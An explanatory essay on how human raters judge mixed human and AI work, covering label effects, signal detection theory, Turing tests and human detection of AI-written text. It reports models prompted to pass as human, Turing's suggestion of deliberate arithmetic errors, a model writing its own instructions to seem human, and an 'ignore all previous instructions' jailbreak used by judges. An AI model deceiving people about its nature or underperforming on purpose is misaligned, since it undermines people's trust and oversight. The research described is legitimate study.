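# Do raters reward humanlikeness rather than task success when they judge humans and AI side by side?

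## What a mixed comparison measures, and how the source can enter the score

To measure how well an AI system does some kind of work, researchers often mix its output with work by people and ask human judges to score all of it. Many familiar claims about AI rest on such comparisons, including that it writes poems people enjoy and that it matches professionals at office tasks. In a simple version, a grader reads two reports on whether a small firm should lease or buy its delivery vans, and picks the better one. An accountant wrote one and a language model (the kind of text-producing program behind ChatGPT) wrote the other, with no names attached. After a few hundred such choices, by different graders on different questions, the researchers report that the model won, say, 48 percent of the time.

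The 48 percent figure counts graders' choices without separating the reasons for them, and the quality of the reports is only one possible reason. A grader may mark down the tidier report because they suspect it came from the machine. Another may suspect nothing but be tired of bulleted lists. Or the model may have got a tax rule wrong, in which case its report deserved to lose.

A *rater* is anyone who scores or compares pieces of work; some studies write "judge" or "grader". A *mixed comparison* puts human and machine work before the same raters. In a *blind rating*, nobody tells the rater who or what made the work. *Task success* is how far the work does what the task asked, judged by a stated criterion or an independent check, such as looking up the tax rule. *Humanlikeness* is how much the work seems to come from a person, whatever its quality. A report with two typos and a personal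 complaint may seem very human and still recommend the wrong option. The *believed source* is who or what the rater thinks made the work, and it can be wrong. Liking for a style is separate from humanlikeness and believed source, since a reader can enjoy brisk prose without wondering who produced it.

The *win rate* is the share of paired comparisons in which raters prefer one side, and it depends on how the researchers count ties. Suppose the model's report wins 45 of 100 comparisons, loses 35 and ties 20. Its win rate is 45 percent of all comparisons, 56 percent if the researchers drop the ties, and 55 percent if they count each tie as half a win. The share of "wins or ties" would be 65 percent.

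### Three routes from the source to the score

The source can enter the score most directly when raters are told who made the work. An *author label* tells the rater, truly or falsely, that a human or an AI made it, and the *label effect* is the change in score that the label causes while the work stays the same. To isolate this effect, researchers present the same text under both labels and randomly assign raters to one of them. Since the text is constant and the labels are random, a reliable difference in scores must come from the label. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compares ratings under correct labels, swapped labels and no labels. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) uses a weaker design, in which readers rate a text, are told that an AI wrote it and then rate it again. This design is weaker because readers can see exactly what changed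 between the two ratings and may work out what answer the researchers expect.

Outside such experiments, work often has no trustworthy label, so raters guess whether a person or an AI produced it. To study the effect of these guesses, researchers ask each rater to guess the source as well as rate the work. The guesses matter because raters can score work from one source higher while also giving higher scores to work they believe came from the other. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), participants read justifications for choices in moral dilemmas, some written by people and some by models from the now old GPT-3.5 family. When the dilemmas involved harming someone directly, participants agreed more with the justifications that the models had written, but they also agreed more with those they believed people had written.

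A link between raters' guesses about the source and their ratings does not show which came first. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes four ways that liking a work and believing a person made it can become linked. The belief may make the rater like the work more, or the rater may like the work and reason that only a person could have made something so good. Some impression of the work, such as a sense of intention, may increase both. Or the rater may give one answer and then choose a second to fit it. Online book reviews offer a plausible example of quality affecting belief. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), reviewers who suspected AI authorship also tended to complain of shallow content, and they used "written by a chatbot" to explain a disappointing purchase.

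Asking for the rating before the guess helps only a little, because the rater may have formed a suspicion in the first line. Asking for the guess first is probably worse, since it prompts the rater to think about the source. Chen and colleagues conclude that only a design that manipulates either the liking or the belief can show which causes the other. Comparing beliefs that researchers supply with beliefs that readers form themselves is a partial step. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), the researchers told a random half of their readers how much of a scientific abstract a model had written, and asked the other half to guess.

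The third route does not depend on any belief about the source. Machine text often has typical stylistic features, such as lists, paragraphs of even length or certain clichés, and a rater may like or dislike these. To isolate this route, researchers edit the style and keep the content. Checking whether longer answers tend to win is not enough, because longer answers may also contain more information. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature, such as length, list formatting or jargon. A language model rewrites an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrites that version to weaken it. Human raters choose between the two rewrites. Because both answers have been rewritten, any incidental changes from the rewriting should roughly cancel.

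Edits to a passage's style rarely leave its content unchanged. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran blind comparisons of short literary passages. Readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred human passages to those from ordinarily prompted chatbots, and the preference was stronger when an automatic detector was more confident that a passage was AI-made. After the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, the typical AI quirks largely vanished and the preference reversed. That fits a distaste for machine style, but the retrained model wrote new passages, so the content changed along with the style.

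Removing machine habits from a text, however carefully, also makes it harder to recognise as AI-written, so the edit can change who raters think wrote it as well as its style. An experiment can separate these effects by labelling each version "human" for some raters and "AI" for others. If raters believe the labels, a difference in scores between versions with the same label comes from the style.

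### Detection accuracy and signal detection

How much the guess route can matter depends on whether raters can tell the sources apart. The usual measure is *detection accuracy*, the share of source guesses that are right. When half the items are AI-made, random guessing gives 50 percent. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies and found that accuracies generally clustered around that level, though with a wide spread. Most of the studies pooled all guesses into a single percentage, which hides how accuracy varied within a study.

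Let H be the share of human-made items that a rater calls human, and F the share of AI-made items that the same rater calls human. Suppose an invented rater has H = 0.70 and F = 0.50. This rater is right about 70 percent of the human-made items and 50 percent of the AI-made items, so accuracy is 60 percent when there are equal numbers of each. If H and F stay the same but 80 percent of the items are human-made, the rater's accuracy rises to 66 percent, and a rater who calls everything human scores 80 percent. If 20 percent are human-made, the first rater's accuracy falls to 54 percent.

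Even with an equal mix, accuracy blends two things: how well the rater can tell the sources apart, and how readily the rater says "human". Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates them. It assumes that every item gives the rater some impression of humanness, strong or weak, and that the rater says "human" whenever the impression passes a private threshold. Two formulas follow:

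d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.30) is about −0.52.

For the invented rater, d' is 0.52 − 0 = 0.52. The average human item seems more human than the average AI item by about half a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap heavily. A d' of zero would mean the rater could not tell them apart. With the same d' of 0.52, this rater would be correct about 64 percent of the time if shown one human and one AI item side by side and asked which was which, so accuracies from single items and from pairs are not directly comparable.

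The other number, c, is −(0.52 + 0)/2 = −0.26. Researchers call it the criterion. It gives the distance of the threshold from the neutral midpoint, and the minus sign means that the rater leans towards "human". This rater gives that answer for 60 percent of the items although people made only half of them. Other raters could reach the same accuracy quite differently:

| Rater | H | F | Accuracy | d' | c |
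|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards "human" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| No lean | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Leans towards "AI" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 60% | 0.52 | +0.26 |
| Leans strongly towards "human" | 0.95 | 0.75 | 60% | 0.97 | −1.16 |

The last rater discriminates nearly twice as well by this measure, but the accuracy column does not reflect the difference. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar case from memory research, in which two people score 84 and 74 percent with the same d' of 2.0.

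Reporting only one of the two rates is even worse. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96 percent of the AI portraits but also labeled 68 percent of the real photographs as AI, so the first rate alone would overstate its ability to tell them apart.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that d' is free of the rater's lean only if the impressions follow normal curves with equal spread for both sources, and that plain yes-or-no answers cannot test this. When a rater gets every human item right, d' also needs a correction, because z(1) is infinite. The meaning of c's sign depends on which source is treated as the signal. Chen and colleagues treat "human-made" as the signal, as do the formulas above and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet)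 hyperrealistic*. The portrait study treats AI as the signal, so a negative c there means a lean towards "AI". When raters see a human and a machine item together and know that there is one of each, they cannot lean towards "human" overall, but they can still favour a position. c measures this positional lean in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a signal detection analysis of the Turing test, in which people question hidden partners and try to tell machine from human.

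H and F also determine how much guesses about the source can shift the gap between average scores. Suppose the rater with H = 0.70 and F = 0.50 takes one point off every item he or she believes to be AI-made. Half of the AI items lose the point, but so do 30 percent of the human items, so the gap shifts by only 0.2 points, which is H − F. For raters who cannot tell the sources apart at all, H equals F. Individual items still lose points, but both averages fall by the same amount and the gap does not change.

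### Recognition inside a blind comparison

Raters differ in how much they recognise, and a single win rate can conceal this. Imagine a blind comparison in which 40 percent of raters recognise the AI work. Those raters prefer it 35 percent of the time, and the remaining 60 percent of raters prefer it 60 percent of the time. The observed win rate is

0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.36 + 0.14 = 0.50.

The result looks like a draw, although neither group of raters produced one.

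The gap between 60 and 50 percent may not come from prejudice against AI, because raters who recognise AI work may differ from the others in other ways. They may know the subject better, read more slowly or set a higher standard. If they noticed a real mistake and would have rejected the work whoever had made it, then recognition did not lower the AI's score, and 50 percent is a fair result for this group of raters. Dropping them from the analysis would not help, because that also removes the people most likely to spot mistakes. To find out how much of the gap recognition causes, researchers have to vary recognition at random, for example by assigning random labels or by warning a random half of the raters that some of the work is AI-made.

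Warning people that they might be talking to a chatbot can greatly affect how well they identify their partner. Ramos cites an experiment with 21 participants in which people identified their conversation partner correctly 85 percent of the time if they knew beforehand that it might be a chatbot, and 52 percent of the time if they did not. Both groups were blind in the sense that nobody told them what the partner was. Blind studies can therefore differ in how suspicious their raters are, and two blind studies of the same model may disagree for that reason alone.

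### When a preference for human work is a bias

Raters may prefer the human work because it is better. The accountant may have noticed that the firm's mileage makes leasing expensive, while the model missed it. Researchers can't tell this apart from prejudice by win rate alone, but they can by checking the figures or by showing raters the same report under different author labels.

Raters may also value a work partly for who made it. In *Synthetic Disenchantment* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Julia Minarik imagines two canvases that look exactly alike, one by a person and one by an image generator, and defends the viewer who values the human one more. She argues that calling a work creative is partly a judgment about what its maker did, which is a fact about the work's history that viewers cannot see in the work itself. A counterfeit banknote can look exactly like a real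 one and still be worthless. Minarik adds that art is a project people pursue together, and that current machines do not take part in it.

The opposing suspicion is older than AI. Dutton (1979), in *Artistic Crimes*, describes critics who lavish praise on a painting that turns out to be a forgery. The painting looks no different after the discovery, so perhaps the critics had praised it for the wrong reasons. One reply is that a forgery misrepresents an achievement, and the critics were judging the achievement as well as the painting's appearance. Anthony Cross considers whether a person who entered an image made with the generator Midjourney in an art competition, where the judges did not know how it was made, also misrepresented an achievement.

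The reply works where achievement is at stake, but not for every task. Minarik grants that a medical breakthrough is valuable as a medical breakthrough, whoever or whatever produced it. Much the same holds for the report on delivery vans. If graders are told to pick the report with the sounder advice, marking one down because a machine wrote it is a bias, since the score was supposed to depend on the advice. The case is less clear for a letter of condolence, because the recipient may care most that a person took the time to write it. Whether a preference counts as bias therefore depends on the question the rater had to answer. Researchers do not always make that question precise, and one like "Which is better?" lets raters decide for themselves whether authorship counts.

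## Conversation: the Turing test, where seeming human is the whole score

Judges in a Turing test are asked only to identify who or what wrote the answers, so they know that authorship counts. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game for three people. A man and a woman, both out of sight, answer typed questions from an interrogator, who tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

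In the version of the Turing test that most researchers now treat as standard, a judge exchanges text messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and has to say which is the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. There are no ties, so a judge who guesses is right half the time, and a machine passes if judges do no better than that. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the lower bar people often quote, fooling 30 percent of judges, comes from a separate prediction. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes.

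The judge in a Turing test decides whether a witness is human or a machine, so a witness succeeds by seeming human. The judge isn't asked whether the answers were correct or the conversation was pleasant. Turing saw that correct answers could even hurt a machine's chances. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness waits about 30 seconds before giving an answer that is 100 too low. Later in the paper, he considers the objection that an interrogator could unmask a machine by its perfect arithmetic, and replies that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. He also granted that the game might be unfair to machines, since a man pretending to be a machine would fail at the first long sum. A machine might think, but in a way so unlike ours that it lost every time. Turing replied that this objection need not trouble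 us if a machine did manage to play well.

### The Loebner Prize

From 1991 to 2019, an annual contest called the Loebner Prize rewarded the program that judges found most human. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, where Shieber served as a referee. The organisers knew that no program could pass as human if judges could ask anything, so they limited each program and person to a single declared topic and required judges to chat naturally, without "trickery or guile". Ten judges talked for about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people.

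Five of the ten took the winning program for a human. Its programmer, Joseph Weintraub, had declared its topic to be "whimsical conversation", so when it parroted a judge's sentence or changed the subject for no reason, it was only being whimsical. Shieber asked Weintraub afterwards how he would have caught his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program later repeated it, which the rules did not allow. (Bad luck helped the programs a little too. Equipment failures had cut the number of humans to two, the minimum that the judges had been promised, so a judge who ranked a program in the top two had to call it human. The organisers thought this could explain two of the errors at most.)

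Evasion had already worked in a 1972 experiment, in which psychiatrists read conversations with real paranoid patients and with PARRY, a program that imitated one, and did no better than chance at telling them apart. PARRY ignored questions, as a paranoid patient may well do. Shieber complained that the Loebner contest rewarded "cheap tricks like parrying and insertion of random typing errors". He compared it to a yearly prize for human-powered flight founded in 1492. The first winner has springs on his shoes, and because the next contest is only a year away, everybody else builds bigger springs. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes a later Loebner entry that claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. The contest rules also controlled typing speed, so that judges could not identify programs by how fast they typed.

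Judges mistook some of the humans for machines. In 1991, three judges thought Cynthia Clay, who answered questions about Shakespeare, was a computer, and at least one of them reasoned that no human could know that much about him. This kind of mistake later became known as the *confederate effect*, after the contest's word for its hidden humans. Shah and Henry, in *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction*, examined it in the 2003 contest, in which nine judges scored two humans and eight programs. One judge rated a human "definitely a machine" and the winning program, Jabberwock, "probably a human".

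Shah and Henry gave transcripts with the names removed to schoolchildren and undergraduates. Of the 25 who read that judge's conversation with the human, only 4 agreed that the human was a machine, while 19 thought the judge was one. Another judge had also marked the same man as a probable machine, and 19 of the 31 people who read that conversation agreed, so the result wasn't due only to one odd judge. On average across all nine judges, both humans still finished ahead of Jabberwock.

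In the 2008 contest, a judge mistook an international student for a machine. Shah and Warwick, in *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue*, suspect cultural differences, because the student kept returning questions instead of answering them. Weintraub's program had benefited from a similar habit. Evidently, judges may interpret dodging a question as mischief in one witness and as a malfunction in another.

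### Three-party tests with language models

The older programs did not pass a free-ranging test, but Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that newer systems did. They ran two experiments and publicly registered their hypotheses before each. One used 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, and the other used 158 participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the hidden human. The judge chatted with a human and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human, rated their confidence and wrote down a reason. The experiments produced 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

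The machine witnesses were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that spots keywords and turns the user's sentences into questions. ELIZA served as a check, because if judges could not identify even ELIZA as a machine, a 50 percent result for a better system might only mean that the judges were not trying.

| System and prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
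|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The percentages are win rates. The minimal prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human. It also supplied recent news and facts that participants would know, such as how much the study paid. The persona prompt also asked the model to play a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so the results in the top rows come from a strong prompt rather than a typical one.

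Without the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human 36 percent of the time instead of 73, and LLaMa 38 percent instead of 56. The models were the same in both conditions, so GPT-4.5's ability in mathematics or law did not change, and the 37-point difference reflects how it presented itself.

The bottom two rows also suggest that judges weren't looking for ability. Judges picked GPT-4o and ELIZA about equally often, even though GPT-4o can draft a contract or explain a proof and ELIZA has no knowledge of anything. One judge who chose ELIZA wrote "they were sarcastic" and another "I don't think AI would be so rude", which suggests that they expected a chatbot to behave differently. GPT-4o, with nothing to disguise its usual manner, presumably behaved as judges expected a chatbot to.

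Each system in that tie played only about 130 games, so the true difference could be some ten points in either direction. More importantly, GPT-4o had only the minimal prompt. In an earlier test, judges who met one witness at a time judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77 percent of the time. That format lets judges lean towards "human", so the 77 percent is not strictly comparable with the 21 percent under the minimal prompt. Still, the gap makes it hard to treat either number as a measure of the model's intelligence.

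### What judges asked and what gave the machine away

Judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. Only 12 percent of games included the questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing had imagined. To explain their verdicts, judges most often cited how the witness wrote, such as a typo (27 percent of reasons), followed by the flow of the exchange (23 percent), though many could say only that it felt right.

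Judges often asked about the weather or about human experiences, but these were among the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen note that the text used to train models is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Judges were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried a jailbreak, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with. One of the most reliable reasons judges gave for deciding that a witness was human was that the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". Neither familiarity with language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently helped.

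Judges correctly picked the human in only 27 percent of games against GPT-4.5 with its persona, well below the 50 percent expected if they could not tell the two apart. For a choice between a human and a machine shown together, d' is √2 times z(accuracy), or about −0.87 here. The negative sign means that the judges as a group responded to a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the people but tended to draw the wrong conclusion from it. This could be taken to mean that the model failed, but Jones and Bergen answer that real people differ in the same way, and that one of two human witnesses might well seem more human than the other. They also suggest that the people might have done as well as the model if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. On their account, judges compare each witness with their own ideas of what a person and an AI are like, and a machine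 can fit the idea of a person better than a real person does.

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute games and 205 new participants from Prolific. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and used the same persona. Both language models still passed, with GPT-5 winning 59 percent of its games and LLaMa 56 percent. ELIZA won 17 percent. LLaMa had won 65 percent against Prolific judges in the shorter games. The extra time may have helped the judges a little, but a drop of nine points on about 150 games could also be chance.

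Machines have done worse in speech than in typed chat. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 judgments of dialogues involving 28 people and nine systems that listen and answer aloud, and none of the systems passed (*Human or Machine?*). Typed chat hides the voice, as Turing wanted, so the machine doesn't have to imitate one of the harder parts of seeming human.

In UC San Diego's news release on the typed tests, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won because they made mistakes like a human. He adds that they can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so. A test in Finland a few months ago is relevant to this second point because the model wrote its own instructions.

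### A longer test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail and registered the prediction that Finnish judges would beat chance. They expected this because models see much less Finnish than English in training, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. They then described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. The model wrote that the aim was "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to be credible as an ordinary person. It recommended incomplete sentences, forgotten details and the odd evasive reply, and warned against lists and balanced arguments. This newer model could work out what would seem human, at least when someone asked it to plan first. Segersven and Henttonen added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible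 clue.

Thirty-six people completed the test, each acting as judge in one game and as the human witness in another. The judge wrote a question, saw both answers together, made a guess and explained it, then repeated this at least twice more before giving a final verdict. There was no time limit, and games took between 30 and 100 minutes. The researchers counted a verdict as undecided if the judge chose the lowest level of confidence. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right (47 percent), 16 were wrong (44 percent) and 3 were undecided (8 percent). Their score is the number of right verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by all 36 verdicts. This gives (17 − 16)/36, or 0.03, where 0 is chance.

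Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass, but it is a weaker one than the Californian result. With 36 judges, the margin of error on that score runs from roughly −0.30 to +0.36, so the test could have missed a moderate ability to spot the model. It also didn't include ELIZA to check whether these judges could catch a poor imitation.

The judges made 178 guesses along the way, and their explanations show that about a third relied mainly on language (word choice, grammar, typing errors). Those guesses were wrong much more often than right, with a score of −0.35. In 23 of the 178, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and 2 of those guesses were right, 15 wrong and 6 undecided. In one game, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their 10-year-old selves, and one witness advised buying Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge chose the other as the human because of a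 missing comma and a colloquial verb form.

Segersven and Henttonen cite earlier imitation games in which language was normally the best giveaway when a person posed as a member of a group they didn't belong to. Here the judges applied that method, which is sound for catching human impostors, to a language model, which has different weaknesses. They did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes (0.14), or probed for the known limits of language models (0.29, though from only 24 guesses). But the judges who looked for a personal self at least once were less confident in their final verdicts.

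### Would better questions test ability?

A defender of the Turing test can fairly object that most of these judges wasted their questions. Turing's own example of good questioning is an oral examination on a sonnet. The examiner asks why the poet wrote "a summer's day" instead of "a spring day", and the witness replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one, and the examiner brings up Christmas. It is hard to see how a witness could keep this up without understanding the poem. Shieber quotes a warning that the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who headed the Loebner committee, gave years before the contest: tacit limits on questioning lead people to overestimate computers. By that standard, five minutes of chat about the weekend is also a restricted test, even if the judges imposed the restriction themselves.

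There is some evidence for the objection. The Californian undergraduates asked more logic and mathematics questions than the Prolific judges and were right more often. But they were also more accurate with almost every other kind of question, and they shared a campus with the people they were trying to recognise, so the logic questions may explain little of the difference. Segersven and Henttonen describe a stronger example, a test among rock climbers. The model used the slang and got the facts right, but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Judges with first-hand experience of a subject can apparently find gaps that small talk does not reveal.

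Jones's results weigh against the objection, since people who only read transcripts of finished interrogations did about as well as those who had asked the questions. That casts doubt on the value of steering the conversation live. The questions may still matter, though, because the readers could see the answers to whatever the first judge had asked.

The larger difficulty is that hard questions expose a machine only if it answers them worse than people do. ELIZA could not have discussed the sonnet for two lines, but a current model can, and it can also do the long sum at once. A quick and faultless answer now makes a witness seem like a machine, so an attentive judge would identify a model that answered every question as well as it could. Clay's knowledge of Shakespeare counted against her in the same way in 1991. The model in the Finnish test had instructions to forget things, and in the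 California test a gap in a witness's knowledge was among the best signs that the witness was human.

Holding back convincingly takes skill, because the model has to know what an ordinary 19-year-old would not know. Jones and Bergen are right that simple tricks alone would not let a machine beat more than half of the real people it is compared with, and ELIZA's 23 percent supports them. But the skill is impersonation, which can vary a great deal while the rest of the model stays the same, as the two GPT-4.5 rows show. Jones and Bergen propose future tests with experts in AI or psychology as judges, with money at stake, or with practice and feedback. Such judges might catch far more machines, probably by learning which habits give a machine away. A model could then fall from 73 percent to 30 without getting any worse at answering questions.

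## Who recognises AI-written text, and what recognition does to the rating

Readers of a finished text cannot question its author, so they have less to go on than a judge in a Turing test, and most do badly at guessing who wrote it. Ramos drew 34 estimates of detection accuracy from his 30 studies and put a 95 percent confidence interval around each. Accuracy was reliably above 50 percent in all three estimates for voices, three of the seven for images, and only two of the 24 for text. One of those two text estimates came from Hungarian readers of short narratives, who were right 66 percent of the time, and the other came from the people forewarned that their chat partner might be a bot.

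That count probably understates how well people recognise AI-written text. Ramos based each interval on the number of raters, as though each had made a single guess, and 12 of the 30 studies had 21 raters or fewer. With 20 raters, accuracy has to exceed about 72 percent for the whole interval to lie above 50 percent, and with two raters even a perfect score isn't enough. Two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-generated personal statements with 97 and 99 percent accuracy, and two poetry critics both picked out an AI-generated poem, but by this method neither result could count as above chance.

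Other weaknesses could bias the review's findings in either direction. Ramos searched one database, screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 results, and warns that the database may miss papers, especially in computer science. The tasks ranged from spinal scan reports to restaurant reviews, and he judged them too different to pool. So the review supports a claim about typical raters in typical studies, but doesn't establish whether some people are much better at recognising AI-written text.

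### Untrained readers and their wrong cues

Readers' accuracy had fallen to chance before ChatGPT existed. For *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) recruited 780 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read five short texts of one kind (stories, local news or recipes), some written by people and the rest by either GPT-2 or its much larger successor, GPT-3. Readers were right 57.9 percent of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9 percent with GPT-3. Their confidence was almost the same with both models, and with GPT-3 they called about two thirds of the texts human.

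When Clark and colleagues sorted 150 of the readers' explanations, nearly half of the comments concerned form, such as spelling and tone, and only a quarter concerned content. Readers drew opposite conclusions from the same features. Some took bad grammar as a sign of a human author, while others believed that machines could not yet write grammatically. One reader judged a GPT-3 story to be human-written because its pirate wanted to be at home with his wife and son, a desire the reader thought a machine wouldn't understand.

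Brief training helped a little. A further 1,170 people first received either written advice, three practice texts with the answers explained, or three pairs of human and machine texts to compare. Accuracy rose to 52, 55 and 53 percent respectively. Only the practice texts produced a reliable overall gain, and it was not reliable within any single kind of text. The gain was largest for stories. Before training, readers judged about 60 percent of the human stories and 64 percent of the AI stories to be human. After practice, the figure for AI stories fell to 47 percent, while the figure for human stories stayed at about 60 percent.

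In a larger study, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) showed 4,600 people self-descriptions of the kind found on dating sites, job sites and rental listings. In the three main experiments, people distinguished AI-written from human-written descriptions with between 50 and 52 percent accuracy. Paying them for right answers did not improve accuracy, and neither did telling them after each guess whether they were right.

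However, participants agreed with each other slightly more often than chance would produce, so they must have shared some ideas about what AI writing looks like, and many of those ideas were wrong. They tended to take grammatical problems, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, when texts with these features were more often human. They also took the first person and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but neither indicated the source in these texts.

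The texts did contain useful cues to their source. Jakesch and colleagues had a separate group mark texts as nonsensical or repetitive, without asking who wrote them. A simple rule based on those marks identified the source 58.8 percent of the time, more often than people who were trying to identify it.

The researchers then used what they had learned about people's guesses to select AI texts that should seem human. Participants judged 65.7 percent of these to be human, compared with 51.7 percent of the texts that people had written. Jakesch and colleagues point out that mentioning one's family requires no advance in machine intelligence. Like the introverted persona in the Turing tests, it makes an AI seem more human without making it more capable.

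### People who write with chatbots

Some readers have learned from long experience how chatbots tend to write. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge whether a human or an AI had written non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half the articles came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and a model wrote a counterpart to each from its title, subtitle, source and a target length. The freelancers saw the articles in random order, did not know that the articles came in pairs, and had to explain every decision.

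Four of the nine judges either didn't use language models or didn't use them for writing. They identified 57 percent of the AI articles but also mislabelled about 52 percent of the human ones as AI, a d' of about 0.1. The other five regularly wrote or edited with these models. On the same 60 articles, they identified 93 percent of the AI ones and mislabelled about 3 percent of the human ones, a d' of about 3.3. Both groups were confident, averaging 4.0 and 4.4 on a five-point scale, so confidence would have been a poor guide to who judged well.

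The five experts judged 240 more articles, and Russell and colleagues took the majority vote on each. Over all 300 articles, the vote was wrong once, when most of the experts judged an AI article to be human-written. The experts received no training or feedback. The researchers had found one strong performer among their first five annotators and then recruited four more people with a similar background. All four did well, so the five experts were not just lucky top scorers picked from a large pool.

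Paraphrasing the AI articles to disguise them caused no errors in the experts' majority vote. For a harder test, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they looked for, compiled these into a guidebook, and told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that would get past someone using it. The majority vote was again right on all 60 articles, although the experts were less confident.

Individual experts were less reliable than the vote of all five. One caught only 17 percent of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones, having come to treat contractions and slang as signs of human writing. Another caught most of the disguised articles but mislabelled 23 percent of the human articles in that batch as AI-written. The vote stayed accurate because the five relied on different clues. One noticed that AI articles kept quoting people called Emily or Sarah, and another looked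 for quotations in which every speaker sounded alike.

Vocabulary was the most common clue, appearing in 53 percent of explanations, with words like "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament". Sentence structure came next at 36 percent, including listing things in threes. About a quarter of explanations mentioned grammar. The experts had learned that people make more mistakes than models do, while novices believe the opposite. Nearly as many explanations mentioned originality, which makes recognition hard to separate from quality, because an expert who finds an article dull is judging both its source and its merit.

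A few such people barely raise a group's average accuracy. If one rater in ten were as good as these experts and the rest were like the four novices, overall accuracy would be 57 percent. This is close to the 58 percent that Ramos calculates for texts used to judge an author's competence, such as application statements and academic papers. An average of that size could come from many raters with slight ability or a few with strong ability. Regular users of language models probably also make up a fair share of the readers of the AI manuals studied in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, but it is unclear how many of the reviewers who suspected a chatbot had recognised its writing.

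In the Californian Turing tests, by contrast, frequent chatbot use did not consistently help judges identify the AI. The models wrote short messages in the voice of a slangy teenager, which left little room for stock phrases or suspicious quotations. Using a chatbot is also a less demanding test of expertise than writing with one for a living.

The experts' word lists will become outdated, because Russell and colleagues tested models from 2024. *StoryScope* (2026) notes that GPT-5.4, for example, uses far fewer em-dashes. But its analysis of more than 50,000 AI stories also found signs of AI writing beyond wording. A classifier that used only narrative choices performed over 97 percent as well as one that also used surface style. This result doesn't show whether human readers notice those choices.

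### The same excerpts before expert and general readers

Some readers may recognise AI writing and rate it lower as a result. The experiment with retrained models by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, mentioned earlier, has the most detailed evidence. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts by the author being imitated. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

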